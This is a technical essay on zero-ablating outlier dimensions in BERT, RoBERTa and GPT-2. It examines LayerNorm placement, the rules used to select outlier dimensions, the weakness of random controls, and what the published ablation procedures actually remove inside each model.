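# Ablating single outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT language models

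## The models, the outlier dimensions and the experiment

An outlier dimension is a coordinate in a language model's internal vectors whose value is far from those of the other coordinates on most inputs. Transformers, the family of neural networks that includes Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models, often have a few. Around 2021, researchers began ablating these coordinates in trained models, which means setting them to zero, and measuring how much worse the predictions became. In BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, ablating one or two of the 768 coordinates can ruin the predictions, while ablating the same number at random barely affects them. In GPT-type models, the damage ranges from severe to none. Measuring the damage is simple, but it is much harder to establish what it proves about the coordinate, for reasons that depend on how the models compute.

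### From a token to a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a vector for the token's position. BERT also adds a vector for the text segment the token belongs to, and normalises the sum. The result is the token's first hidden state, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2. A dimension is one entry of that list, so dimension 308 means the entry at index 308, for every token and after every layer.

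The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the models just named. A layer has two parts, or sublayers. Self-attention computes, for each token, a set of weights over the tokens visible to it, and forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. The feed-forward network works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write for a whole layer as

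$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ covers both sublayers. (BERT also normalises after each addition.) Because of this running sum, researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream. Addition works index by index, so a large number at index 308 tends to stay at index 308 until a later layer adds something that cancels it or a normalisation step shrinks it. After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

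Nothing in this design obviously favours one index over another. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that layers read from and write to the hidden state through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, build the matching rotation into every matrix, and get the same function with completely different coordinates. A strong feature should therefore spread over many indices, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each, or about one part in 28 when $d = 768$. The normalisation step depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, but the paper's experiments ruled it out as the cause of the outliers in the models it studied. Trained transformers nonetheless put very large values at particular indices, so one can ablate an outlier by zeroing a single coordinate.

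### Filling blanks and predicting the next token

BERT and GPT-2 have similar parts but learned different tasks. BERT's task is masked language modelling, in which the model has to recover a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. According to *BERT* (2018), a mask marker replaces a chosen token 80% of the time, so "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that a random token replaces it 10% of the time and that it otherwise stays the same. RoBERTa learned the same kind of task.

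OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, on 40GB of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The model predicts each word from only the words to its left, and it makes a prediction at every position instead of at 15% of them, as in BERT's training. BERT and GPT-2 scores therefore measure different tasks, so a comparison between the two families has to use the change in each score under ablation rather than the raw scores.

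### LayerNorm and its two positions

Both families use layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers in the hidden state on a steady scale. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries it computes a mean and a variance across the entries,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2,$$

and then produces

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j .$$

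The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each dimension has its own learned scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$, which are the same for every token. Ba, Kiros and Hinton designed the operation in *Layer Normalization* (2016) to compute its statistics from one case at a time and to run identically in training and in use.

The mean and variance are computed over all 768 entries, so changing one entry also changes the normalised values of the other 767. The effect is negligible if the entry was ordinary, but may be large if it was huge. It is still unclear how much a trained model needs this rescaling. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how every LayerNorm can be removed from every GPT-2 model through further training, raising the largest model's loss by only 0.03. That removal is gradual, so the weights have time to adjust, which they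 don't in an ablation.

Where LayerNorm sits matters as much as what it computes. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare two layouts. With $F$ for a sublayer, and an arrow for "becomes", they are:

$$\text{post-LN (BERT):}\quad x \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-LN (GPT-2):}\quad x \leftarrow x + F\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\big)$$

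In the post-LN layout, each layer ends with a LayerNorm, so the hidden states it outputs are normalised. In the pre-LN layout, each sublayer gets a normalised copy of the running sum, but the sum itself stays unnormalised until a final LayerNorm just before the prediction.

In BERT, the last step of each layer sets entry $j$ to $\gamma_j$ times a normalised value plus $\beta_j$, so experimenters can make that entry exactly zero for every token by setting both parameters to zero. GPT-2 has no parameters that do this to its running sum, so experimenters have to intervene somewhere else.

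### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Three groups described the outliers within about a year of one another. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found them by looking for unusual scaling factors and biases in BERT's LayerNorms, then zeroed them to test the effect. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) found them in the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa and traced them to the vectors that encode position. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) called them rogue dimensions and showed that often just one to three of them dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, but do not dominate the model's predictions to the same degree.

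An outlier dimension is one whose values or LayerNorm parameters are far from those of the other dimensions for most inputs. Luo and colleagues collected about 3.6 million hidden states from RoBERTa. The largest entry was at index 588 in all of them, and the smallest was at index 77 in 88%. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeats Kovaleva's experiments, which start from the LayerNorm parameters, and lists the same two indices. Two different methods therefore identify the same dimensions, at least in this model.

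A dimension can be "far from the others" because its values have a large average and hardly change from token to token, or because they vary widely between tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, another transformer of the period, Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average of 180 in one dimension and about −0.08 over all the others. An average that large is a constant offset, even if the values also vary around it. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average first, so it measures only the variation. Across the models it covers, the single most variable dimension accounts for about 9% of total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% in individual models. That is far more than an even share, but most of the variance is still in other dimensions. Setting a dimension to zero removes both the offset and the variation.

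Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. A massive activation is one extreme number at one token, whereas an outlier dimension is extreme for most tokens throughout the text. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In their example from LLaMA2-7B, a next-token model from Meta, at most four numbers out of roughly 40,000 qualify. They lie in two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and the largest is around 2,000 against a median of 0.2. Sun and colleagues also searched the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA2 for outlier dimensions, using an earlier published criterion. They found 10 and 25, none of which coincided with the dimensions of the massive activations.

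The distinction is less clear in the older, smaller models. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-2's massive activations appear only at the starting token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions in all their models, including GPT-2, were especially sensitive to full stops or to the first position. A dimension may therefore look extreme on average over short texts in large part because of one token.

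### Zeroing a dimension and scoring the result

Zero ablation means setting a component to zero, letting the rest of the network run as usual and measuring how the output changes. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct token. Over $N$ predictions,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the right answer in case $i$. Lower is better. The exponential $e^{L}$ is the perplexity, which is easier to picture. The intact BERT-base has a loss of 2.30 on the text that Kovaleva and colleagues used, and $e^{2.30}$ is about 10, so the model does as well as if it were choosing evenly among ten candidates for each blank. Small differences in loss can mislead the eye, because every added unit multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7.

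Loss measures predictions against the correct answer. Timkey and van Schijndel wanted to know how much ablation changed the predictions, whether or not they were correct, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the probabilities before and after ablation. If ablating a dimension moves probability among wrong answers, the divergence can be large even when the loss changes less. Other experiments score the model on a language task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

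### Why the result was a surprise

By 2021 much research had shown that BERT tolerates pruning, the permanent removal of weights to make a model smaller. Puccetti and colleagues put the tolerable loss at 30–40% of the model. Text Machine Lab's *BERT Busters* (2021), a blog post by the group behind the paper of the same name, said that one can often remove half of the parameters. But when Kovaleva's group changed 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, its accuracy on MNLI, a benchmark of inference between sentences, fell by more than 25 points. The 48 parameters were one scaling factor and one bias for each of two dimensions in each of the twelve layers.

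According to Text Machine Lab, the pruning studies had missed this because they removed weights by size, or attention components by importance, and neither method removes the same index in every layer.

The figure of 48 makes the result sound stranger than it is. A typical weight in a matrix contributes one term to a sum of hundreds, whereas these 48 numbers control two whole coordinates of the hidden state at every token and after every layer. But two coordinates are only about 0.3% of 768, and zeroing two random ones changes as many parameters and does almost no harm. The main question is why these two coordinates differ so much from the rest.

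### Three readings of the damage

Zeroing an outlier dimension may hurt the model because the dimension carries information. Its value varies from token to token, later layers use that variation, and zeroing destroys it. Puccetti and colleagues give evidence for this. In BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outlier entries correlates with how often the token occurred in the training text, and BERT without its outliers predicts common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom. If lost information were the only cause, replacing the dimension with its average should hurt about as much as replacing it with zero, since both remove the variation.

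The network may instead rely on a constant. Later weights could have adapted to a large, steady value at that index, as they would to a bias term. Removing the value would then do harm even though it doesn't help tell tokens apart. The best-known evidence comes from massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity, but it stayed at 5.47 when they set the same four to their average values. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes massive activations in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen whose size stays fixed whatever the input. Outlier dimensions in BERT may not behave the same way, because they are defined very differently from massive activations.

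The remaining possibility is that the intervention itself causes much of the damage. Zeroing a value that is always huge creates an off-distribution hidden state, one that the trained network never produces on ordinary input. The next LayerNorm then computes a different mean and variance, which gives the other 767 entries an unusual scale. Large enough deletions can do harm regardless of what they remove. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing 256 arbitrary directions from a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, a small next-token model, caused a relative performance drop of 0.42 on a bracket-matching task, though only 0.02 on a parity task. Zeroing two random dimensions in BERT does almost nothing, so the damage doesn't come from zeroing just any two dimensions. The change in LayerNorm statistics could still be responsible, because a random dimension holds an ordinary value and removing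 it barely affects the mean or variance.

When zeroing a single coordinate breaks a model, the damage may show that the dimension carries information, that the network relies on a constant there, or that the intervention pushed later layers off-distribution. These explanations can all be partly true of one dimension, and they are hard to separate. For instance, setting the coordinate to its average restores a constant that later weights may use, but it also brings the LayerNorm statistics back close to normal, so a recovery would fit either of the last two explanations.

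## Choosing the dimensions to zero and the dimensions to compare them with

An experimenter has to choose which suspect dimensions to zero and which others to compare them with, and both choices limit what they can conclude from the damage. Five groups have published selection rules, based on the LayerNorm parameters, the hidden states, or the harm that zeroing does. Their controls vary less. Most of the groups zero an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions, which match the suspect dimensions in number but in little else.

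### Selecting by LayerNorm parameters

Kovaleva and colleagues choose dimensions from the model's weights alone, without running any text through it. In each layer of BERT-base they take the 768 scaling factors and 768 biases of the LayerNorm that ends the layer, and compute the mean and standard deviation (σ) of each set. Dimension $j$ passes in that layer if

$$|\gamma_j-\bar\gamma|\ge 3\sigma_\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad |\beta_j-\bar\beta|\ge 3\sigma_\beta .$$

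A dimension that passes in at least half of the layers is an outlier dimension.

Requiring both conditions makes the rule very selective. In each layer of BERT-base, between 4 and 24 scaling factors and between 2 and 9 biases lie beyond 3σ. If the two were independent, about one dimension in every fourteen layers would pass both conditions, but dimensions 308 and 381 pass in more than half of the model's twelve layers.

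The group used these thresholds for four of its six BERT-type models. For BERT-large, the deepest, it lowered the required share of layers to a third. For RoBERTa, whose scaling factors have a slightly different distribution, it lowered 3σ to 2σ to detect the outliers. This loosens the rule considerably, because in a normal distribution about 35 of 768 values lie beyond 2σ and only two beyond 3σ. Adjusting a rule until it finds something is generally poor practice, but it is less worrying here because Luo's group identified RoBERTa's dimensions 77 and 588 from the hidden states.

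### BERT-base, layer by layer

Kovaleva and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation for every layer of BERT-base, along with the values at 308 and 381, so anyone can rerun the test. In layer 9, for instance, dimension 308 has a scaling factor of 1.618, where the mean is 0.831 and the standard deviation 0.042. Its distance from the mean is therefore (1.618 − 0.831)/0.042, or 18.7σ. The same calculation for every layer gives these distances, in units of σ:

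| Layer | 308, scaling factor | 308, bias | 381, scaling factor | 381, bias | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.4 | −13.0 | −6.3 | 1.8 | 308 |
| 2 | −6.8 | −7.5 | −7.2 | 3.6 | 308, 381 |
| 3 | −8.5 | −0.5 | −5.8 | 2.0 | neither |
| 4 | −5.7 | 2.1 | −9.6 | 2.8 | neither |
| 5 | −5.0 | 4.5 | −10.7 | −1.0 | 308 |
| 6 | −3.8 | 7.3 | −11.4 | −6.0 | 308, 381 |
| 7 | −2.2 | 13.0 | −12.4 | −4.8 | 381 |
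| 8 | 11.8 | 15.3 | −15.8 | 5.2 | 308, 381 |
| 9 | 18.7 | 2.6 | −13.5 | 11.8 | 381 |
| 10 | 10.6 | −6.7 | −9.1 | 5.1 | 308, 381 |
| 11 | 13.8 | −9.2 | −10.2 | 18.7 | 308, 381 |
| 12 | −13.3 | 4.9 | −3.6 | 0.0 | 308 |

Dimension 308 passes in eight layers and dimension 381 in seven, both just above the threshold of six. Dimension 308 fails in layer 9 because its bias there is only 2.6σ from the mean, even though its scaling factor is further from the mean in that layer than in any other.

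The rule selects parameters that are extreme in either direction, so Kovaleva and colleagues' description of the outliers as "high-magnitude normalization parameters" is only partly right. Dimension 381 has a large bias, which reaches 1.234 in layer 11, but its scaling factor is below average in every layer and is the smallest of all 768 in layers 4 to 9. Dimension 308 also has a below-average scaling factor in eight of the twelve layers.

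This matters for what an ablation removes. If $\hat{x}$ is the normalised value that enters the last step of LayerNorm, then the outputs at the two dimensions are

$$\text{308, layer 9:}\quad 1.618\,\hat{x}+0.129 \qquad\qquad \text{381, layer 11:}\quad 0.185\,\hat{x}+1.234 .$$

In layer 9, LayerNorm amplifies variation at 308 and adds almost no constant, whereas in layer 11 it damps variation at 381 and adds a large constant. Zeroing 308 may therefore mostly destroy a signal, and zeroing 381 may mostly remove an offset, but checking this requires looking at the hidden states too, because $\hat{x}$ may itself be huge and steady. Both indices also stand out in the feed-forward matrix whose output enters this LayerNorm. On a random Wikipedia passage, the group saw high values at 308 in most layers but at 381 only in layers 7 to 10.

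### Selecting by the hidden states

Timkey and van Schijndel rank dimensions by how much they contribute to cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two hidden states $u$ and $v$ is a sum over dimensions, in which dimension $i$ contributes

$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel average each dimension's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens and divide by the total. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributes 88% of the average similarity and the next largest contributor 0.3%. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three dimensions contribute about 27% each. This method ranks the dimensions but sets no cut-off, so the experimenter has to decide how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel tried one, three and five.

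Because the two tokens are drawn independently, a dimension's average contribution equals the square of the average of $u_i/\lVert u\rVert$, so the dimension ranks high only if that average is far from zero. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a dimension whose values vary widely around zero would rank low however much information it carried. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), by contrast, describes outliers as dimensions with unusually large variance as well as magnitude.

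In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to store and multiply the numbers inside large models in 8 bits instead of 16, but a few huge values ruined the precision of all the others. They therefore defined an outlier as a dimension that reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 6% is about 123 positions, so a massive activation at one or two tokens would not qualify.

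The group chose all three numbers empirically. It chose 6.0 because keeping every value above it in 16 bits stopped the loss of accuracy. It set the two percentages so that its smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier dimension. For the compression itself, it used a looser rule that counts a dimension as an outlier if it has at least one value above 6.0.

The persistence requirements seem to matter more than the threshold. Elhage and colleagues applied only a threshold of 6 to a model with 200 million parameters and found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer. Dettmers and colleagues used their full rule and found at most seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. The number of dimensions that exceed a fixed threshold like 6 also depends on the scale of the model's hidden states, which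 is somewhat arbitrary.

Elhage's group preferred to measure outliers with kurtosis, which doesn't require a threshold. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few are extreme. A high value indicates that a hidden state has outliers but not which dimensions they are in, so researchers can't use it to choose dimensions to ablate.

A relative threshold avoids the problem of scale. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, took one hidden state from each of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments and ranked the absolute values of all entries in a layer together. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1% of that list. Such a dimension is in the top 1% for at least half of the inputs, so at most 2% of the dimensions can qualify. The eight models in the study have between 4 and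 38 outliers in the last layer, out of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions.

Macocco and colleagues require a dimension to be an outlier across inputs within one layer, while Kovaleva's rule requires it to be an outlier across layers. These rules can select different dimensions. In Pythia-12B, a next-token model, most of the last layer's outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so a rule that required a dimension to be an outlier in half the layers would miss them. Two papers may reach different conclusions about what outlier dimensions do because their experiments ablate different kinds of dimension.

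### The same model with different indices

The outlier indices 308 and 381 are specific to one set of trained weights. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the BERT-base weights distributed by Google and by Hugging Face have outliers at different indices and with opposite signs. Puccetti and colleagues found outliers at 218 and 674 in a BERT-base that other researchers had trained from a different random initialization.

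This is expected because the design doesn't favour any particular index. The outlier indices arise by chance during training but are stable. Puccetti's group found the same two at every saved stage of that training run, and *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* reports that outliers survive fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) whatever the task or random seed. An experimenter therefore has to run the selection again for each pretrained model. Someone who took indices 308 and 381 from a paper and zeroed them in a different BERT-base would probably be zeroing two ordinary dimensions and would find no effect.

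The number of outliers can also change. Kovaleva and colleagues trained their own BERT-medium, a smaller BERT with 512 dimensions. Their model had one dimension with both parameters beyond 3σ, while the published BERT-medium has two outliers.

### Defining outliers by the damage they do

Puccetti and colleagues start from extreme LayerNorm parameters, as Kovaleva's group did, but also require that removing the dimension be at least five times more damaging to accuracy on MNLI, the inference benchmark. They added this condition because some dimensions with extreme parameters can be removed without harm. They concede that the definition is not entirely formal. The parameters give a shortlist, and one then has to fine-tune the model and test which candidates lower accuracy when removed.

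The factor of five is presumably relative to the damage from removing a random dimension. In their BERT-base runs, removing a random dimension leaves MNLI accuracy at 84.5%, the same as for the intact model, so almost any measurable drop would meet the condition. They also don't apply the condition rigidly, since they list dimension 674 as an outlier although removing it alone has no clear effect.

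The larger problem is that if outlier dimensions are defined partly by the damage that zeroing them causes, the claim that zeroing them damages the model is circular. No experiment could refute it, because a dimension that proved harmless to zero would not count as an outlier. Timkey and van Schijndel found a dimension in the last layer of XLNet that dominates cosine similarity but barely affects predictions. It is an extreme outlier by their ranking but would not be one under Puccetti's definition.

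Kovaleva and colleagues have a similar problem outside the BERT family. For GPT-2, XLNet and two other models, they skipped the parameter test. They zeroed each dimension in turn, noted the few that raised the loss most, and then zeroed those together. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model depends on the dimensions that do the most damage when zeroed, but it can't show that those dimensions are outliers, because they were selected by their effect on the loss. The GPT-2 result in particular needs separate evidence that the chosen dimension has unusual values.

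The BERT-base experiment is sounder because Kovaleva and colleagues chose dimensions 308 and 381 by their weights and measured the damage separately. They also zeroed every other dimension individually, so they could check whether they had missed a damaging one. A definition based on damage can still be useful if the test measures something other than the damage used in the definition. Puccetti and colleagues select dimensions by the damage to MNLI performance, but they also measure masked-word prediction and other language tasks, and the definition doesn't guarantee that performance on these will drop.

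### What a random control matches

As a control, Kovaleva and colleagues randomly draw as many ordinary dimensions as there are outliers and zero their scaling factors and biases in every layer. They average the loss over 1,000 draws. Puccetti and colleagues use five draws on each of five fine-tuned models. Dettmers and colleagues zero seven random dimensions, and Macocco and colleagues repeat their random ablations with ten seeds.

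The control zeroes randomly chosen dimensions and matches the outlier ablation in the number of dimensions and parameters changed. In BERT-base, zeroing random dimensions raises the loss only from 2.30 to 2.31, so changing LayerNorm parameters isn't harmful in itself.

Comparing an outlier with a typical dimension does not match the size of the change. Zeroing coordinate $j$ moves the hidden state by a distance of $|h_j|$, and Timkey and van Schijndel's figures show roughly how much larger this is for an outlier. In layer 11 of BERT, the average cosine similarity is 0.506, and one dimension contributes 88.4% of it, or 0.447. This contribution is the square of the average ratio of the coordinate to the vector's length, so the dimension must hold at least about 45% of the squared length on average. The other 767 dimensions share at most 55%, or about 0.07% each. Zeroing the outlier therefore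 moves the hidden state roughly 25 times as far as zeroing a typical dimension.

The mismatch is smaller, but still present, in terms of variance, which ignores the constant part. Across the models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, the five most variable dimensions hold about 19% of the variance on average. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, that would leave the others with an average of about 0.02% each.

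*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) removes a learned direction (a weighted combination of dimensions) from a model's internal vectors. It reports that this direction holds between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance, while the random directions used as controls average between 0.05% and 0.26%. Reporting these figures lets readers see how large the confound is, though it doesn't remove it. Papers on outlier dimensions would benefit from reporting the same comparison.

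Count-matched controls are still common. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) zeroes unusually large singular values, which are roughly the strengths of the independent components of a weight matrix. Zeroing all 112,458 of them in Mistral-7B lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, from 81% to 26%, close to chance. The control zeroes 139,423 singular values below the threshold in LLaMA-1-7B and lowers HellaSwag accuracy by 0.7 points. But singular values below the threshold are smaller by definition, so the control removes much less of the matrices than its count suggests. It still lowers accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by 6 to 13 points, so whether the control looks harmless depends on the task.

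### Zeroing the largest parameters instead

Kovaleva and colleagues did make one attempt to control for size. They sorted all the scaling factors in BERT-base by magnitude, wherever they occurred, and zeroed the top 12 together with the biases at the same positions, which makes 24 parameters. They did the same with the 12 largest biases, and then repeated both with 24 pairs, or 48 parameters. The losses were:

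| Zeroed in BERT-base | 24 parameters | 48 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Random pairs | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest scaling factors | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 381 | 2.44 | – |
| Dimension 308 | 3.32 | – |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 | – | 4.53 |

Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that an extreme parameter matters only if it recurs at the same index across the layers. The 48-parameter column supports this, since zeroing both outliers adds 2.23 to the loss, twice as much as zeroing the largest biases. The evidence is much weaker with 24 parameters, where zeroing the largest biases does nearly as much damage as zeroing dimension 308 and more than zeroing dimension 381.

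These sets also overlap with the outliers. According to the published ranks, the largest bias belongs to 308 or 381 in eight of the twelve layers, and the largest scaling factor belongs to 308 in layers 8 to 11. Sorting by size must therefore select some parameters of the same dimensions the sets are meant to be compared with. The 2.72 and 3.21 may come largely from partially ablating 308 and 381, and zeroing large parameters elsewhere could be harmless. Alternatively, zeroing large parameters may be harmful wherever they are. Repeating the sort without 308 and 381 would distinguish between these possibilities and take little compute.

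The comparison shows that zeroing 48 LayerNorm parameters of this size does not always do as much damage. It gives little information about how much the hidden state changes, because it sorts parameters rather than activations. Dimension 381, for example, has a small scaling factor but a large output, so sorting by scaling factor would never select it.

### A control matched for the size of the change

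A better test compares each outlier with ordinary dimensions of similar size. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does this for latents, internal features that are active on only some tokens. It ablates 26 latents associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B and, for comparison, three random sets of 26 that are active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the chosen latents lowers the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating the matched ones raises it slightly, to 4.2%. The size of the intervention therefore probably doesn't explain the drop.

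No ordinary dimension is as large as an outlier dimension, so an outlier can't be compared with a single ordinary dimension of the same size. One could zero many ordinary dimensions instead, but in layer 11 of BERT it would take about 620 of them to remove as much squared length as the largest outlier holds, and zeroing that many would destroy the model for other reasons. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension holds nearly 98% of the squared length, so even zeroing all the others would remove less.

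A workable control would have to push the hidden state rather than zero parts of it. At each token and layer, one would record the outlier's value $h_j$, draw a random direction $r$ of length 1 that leaves index $j$ alone, and replace the hidden state $h$ by

$$h' = h + |h_j|\,r .$$

This control pushes the hidden state in a random direction, exactly as far as zeroing the outlier moves it. One would average the loss over many such pushes and compare it with the loss from the ablation. If the random pushes raised the loss as much, the size of the change could explain the whole effect. If they raised it much less, the outlier coordinate itself would have to matter. That would not show that the coordinate carries information, since the network might depend only on its constant value.

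Even this control would not match the ablation's effect on the next LayerNorm. Zeroing an outlier shortens the hidden state, whereas a random push usually lengthens it, so LayerNorm would tend to scale the remaining entries up after zeroing and down after a random push. A careful experiment would report the changes in the hidden state's mean and variance alongside the loss, and perhaps add a control that matches those changes too.

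None of the five groups reports a control of this kind, and there may be no published one for outlier dimensions. The random controls show convincingly that dimensions 308 and 381 are unusual, but it is still unknown whether zeroing them does more harm than any other change of the same size.

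## What zeroing one dimension changes inside BERT and GPT

Zeroing a dimension in BERT sets the coordinate to exactly zero at the end of every layer. In GPT-2, the published procedure switches off only one of several components that write to the coordinate, so the others still contribute to it. In both models, the ablation can also rescale every other coordinate at the next LayerNorm, and a short calculation gives the size of this side effect.

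### The procedure in BERT

Each BERT layer contains two LayerNorms, one after self-attention and one after the feed-forward network. With $A$ for self-attention and $F$ for the feed-forward network, a layer turns the hidden state $h$ into $h'$ in two steps:

$$u=\mathrm{LN}_{\text{att}}\big(h+A(h)\big),\qquad h'=\mathrm{LN}_{\text{out}}\big(u+F(u)\big).$$

Kovaleva and colleagues zero $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ only in each layer's output LayerNorm, $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{out}}$, for a total of 24 parameters per dimension across the twelve layers. Entry $j$ of every layer's output is therefore zero, whatever the feed-forward network computed.

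The zero then enters the next layer through self-attention and through the skip path, the running sum that bypasses self-attention. Self-attention multiplies the hidden state by three matrices to get its queries, keys and values, and the weights for index $j$ now contribute nothing. If the entry used to hold a nearly constant value $c$, each query, key and value vector loses a nearly constant vector equal to $c$ times the corresponding matrix's column for index $j$. The skip path also carries zero at index $j$ instead of $c$.

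The entry doesn't stay at zero, because self-attention adds its own output at index $j$ and the attention LayerNorm then applies its own scaling factor and bias, which the experimenters did not change. In BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues list 308 and 381 as outliers in both the scaling factors and the biases of that LayerNorm. They also list 308 as an outlier in the bias that self-attention adds to its output. The feed-forward network therefore receives a value at index $j$ that may be far from zero.

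In RoBERTa, the value that reappears in the zeroed coordinate probably includes a large constant. Luo and colleagues found that the attention LayerNorm's bias at index 588 is one of the two largest in every layer, and the largest in the first five. The attention LayerNorm adds this bias to the coordinate in each layer, even though the output LayerNorm has just erased the coordinate's value.

The BERT procedure sets the coordinate to zero after each of the twelve layers, but does not remove it from the computation within them. Self-attention in layers 2 to 12 receives zero at that coordinate, while every feed-forward network receives whatever value the attention sublayer produces there. Self-attention in layer 1 still receives the original value from the embeddings. The zero after layer 12 affects only the part of the model that predicts the masked words.

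A LayerNorm computes its mean and variance before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so zeroing those two parameters doesn't change that LayerNorm's own statistics. The first statistics to change are those of the attention LayerNorm in the next layer.

In preliminary experiments, Kovaleva's group also zeroed the outlier indices in BERT's input embeddings and whole rows of weights in its linear layers. Neither change significantly affected performance or the hidden states, probably because a row of weights in a linear layer is only one source of the value at index $j$, and the skip path and the LayerNorm biases still supply the rest. The output LayerNorm is the only place in a BERT layer where everything passed to the next layer at that index goes through a single pair of parameters.

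### The procedure in GPT-2

GPT-2 has no such place, because the running sum bypasses its LayerNorms. At index $j$, the running sum after the last of $L$ layers is

$$h_j=e_j+p_j+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}A^{(\ell)}_j+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}F^{(\ell)}_j ,$$

where $e_j$ comes from the token embedding, $p_j$ from the position embedding, and the two sums from self-attention and the feed-forward networks.

In GPT-2 large, Kovaleva and colleagues removed only the last sum in each feed-forward network, which produces the output at index $j$. The model has 36 layers and 1,280 dimensions, and each feed-forward network has an inner width of 5,120. The output at index $j$ is a weighted sum of those 5,120 inner values plus a bias, so removing it means zeroing 5,121 parameters per layer. The total over 36 layers is 184,356 parameters, which matches the 0.024% of the model that they report.

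That is nearly 7,700 times as many parameters as ablating one dimension changes in BERT-base, but it removes the dimension less completely. The embeddings and self-attention still write to the coordinate, and every LayerNorm and sublayer still reads it. The nearest equivalent in BERT is zeroing rows of the linear layers, which had no significant effect. If GPT-2 degrades less than BERT, part of the reason may be that the experiment removed less of the dimension's influence.

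How much of the outlier the ablation removes depends on which component produces the large values. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that outliers in transformers come mostly from the feed-forward networks. If that holds for the dimension Kovaleva's group chose, their procedure removes most of the outlier. But Kovaleva's group doesn't report the coordinate's remaining value, so it's unclear whether they ablated the outlier or only reduced it.

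The procedure could even leave the coordinate further from zero in some layers. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in GPT-2 and other model families appear in the early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle and vanish in the last layer. A value can vanish from a running sum only if some sublayer adds nearly its opposite. If the feed-forward networks write the value and self-attention cancels it, silencing the feed-forward networks would remove the value but might leave the opposite value that self-attention adds. This is speculative, since self-attention would also respond to the change. Printing the coordinate's value before and after the ablation would settle the question.

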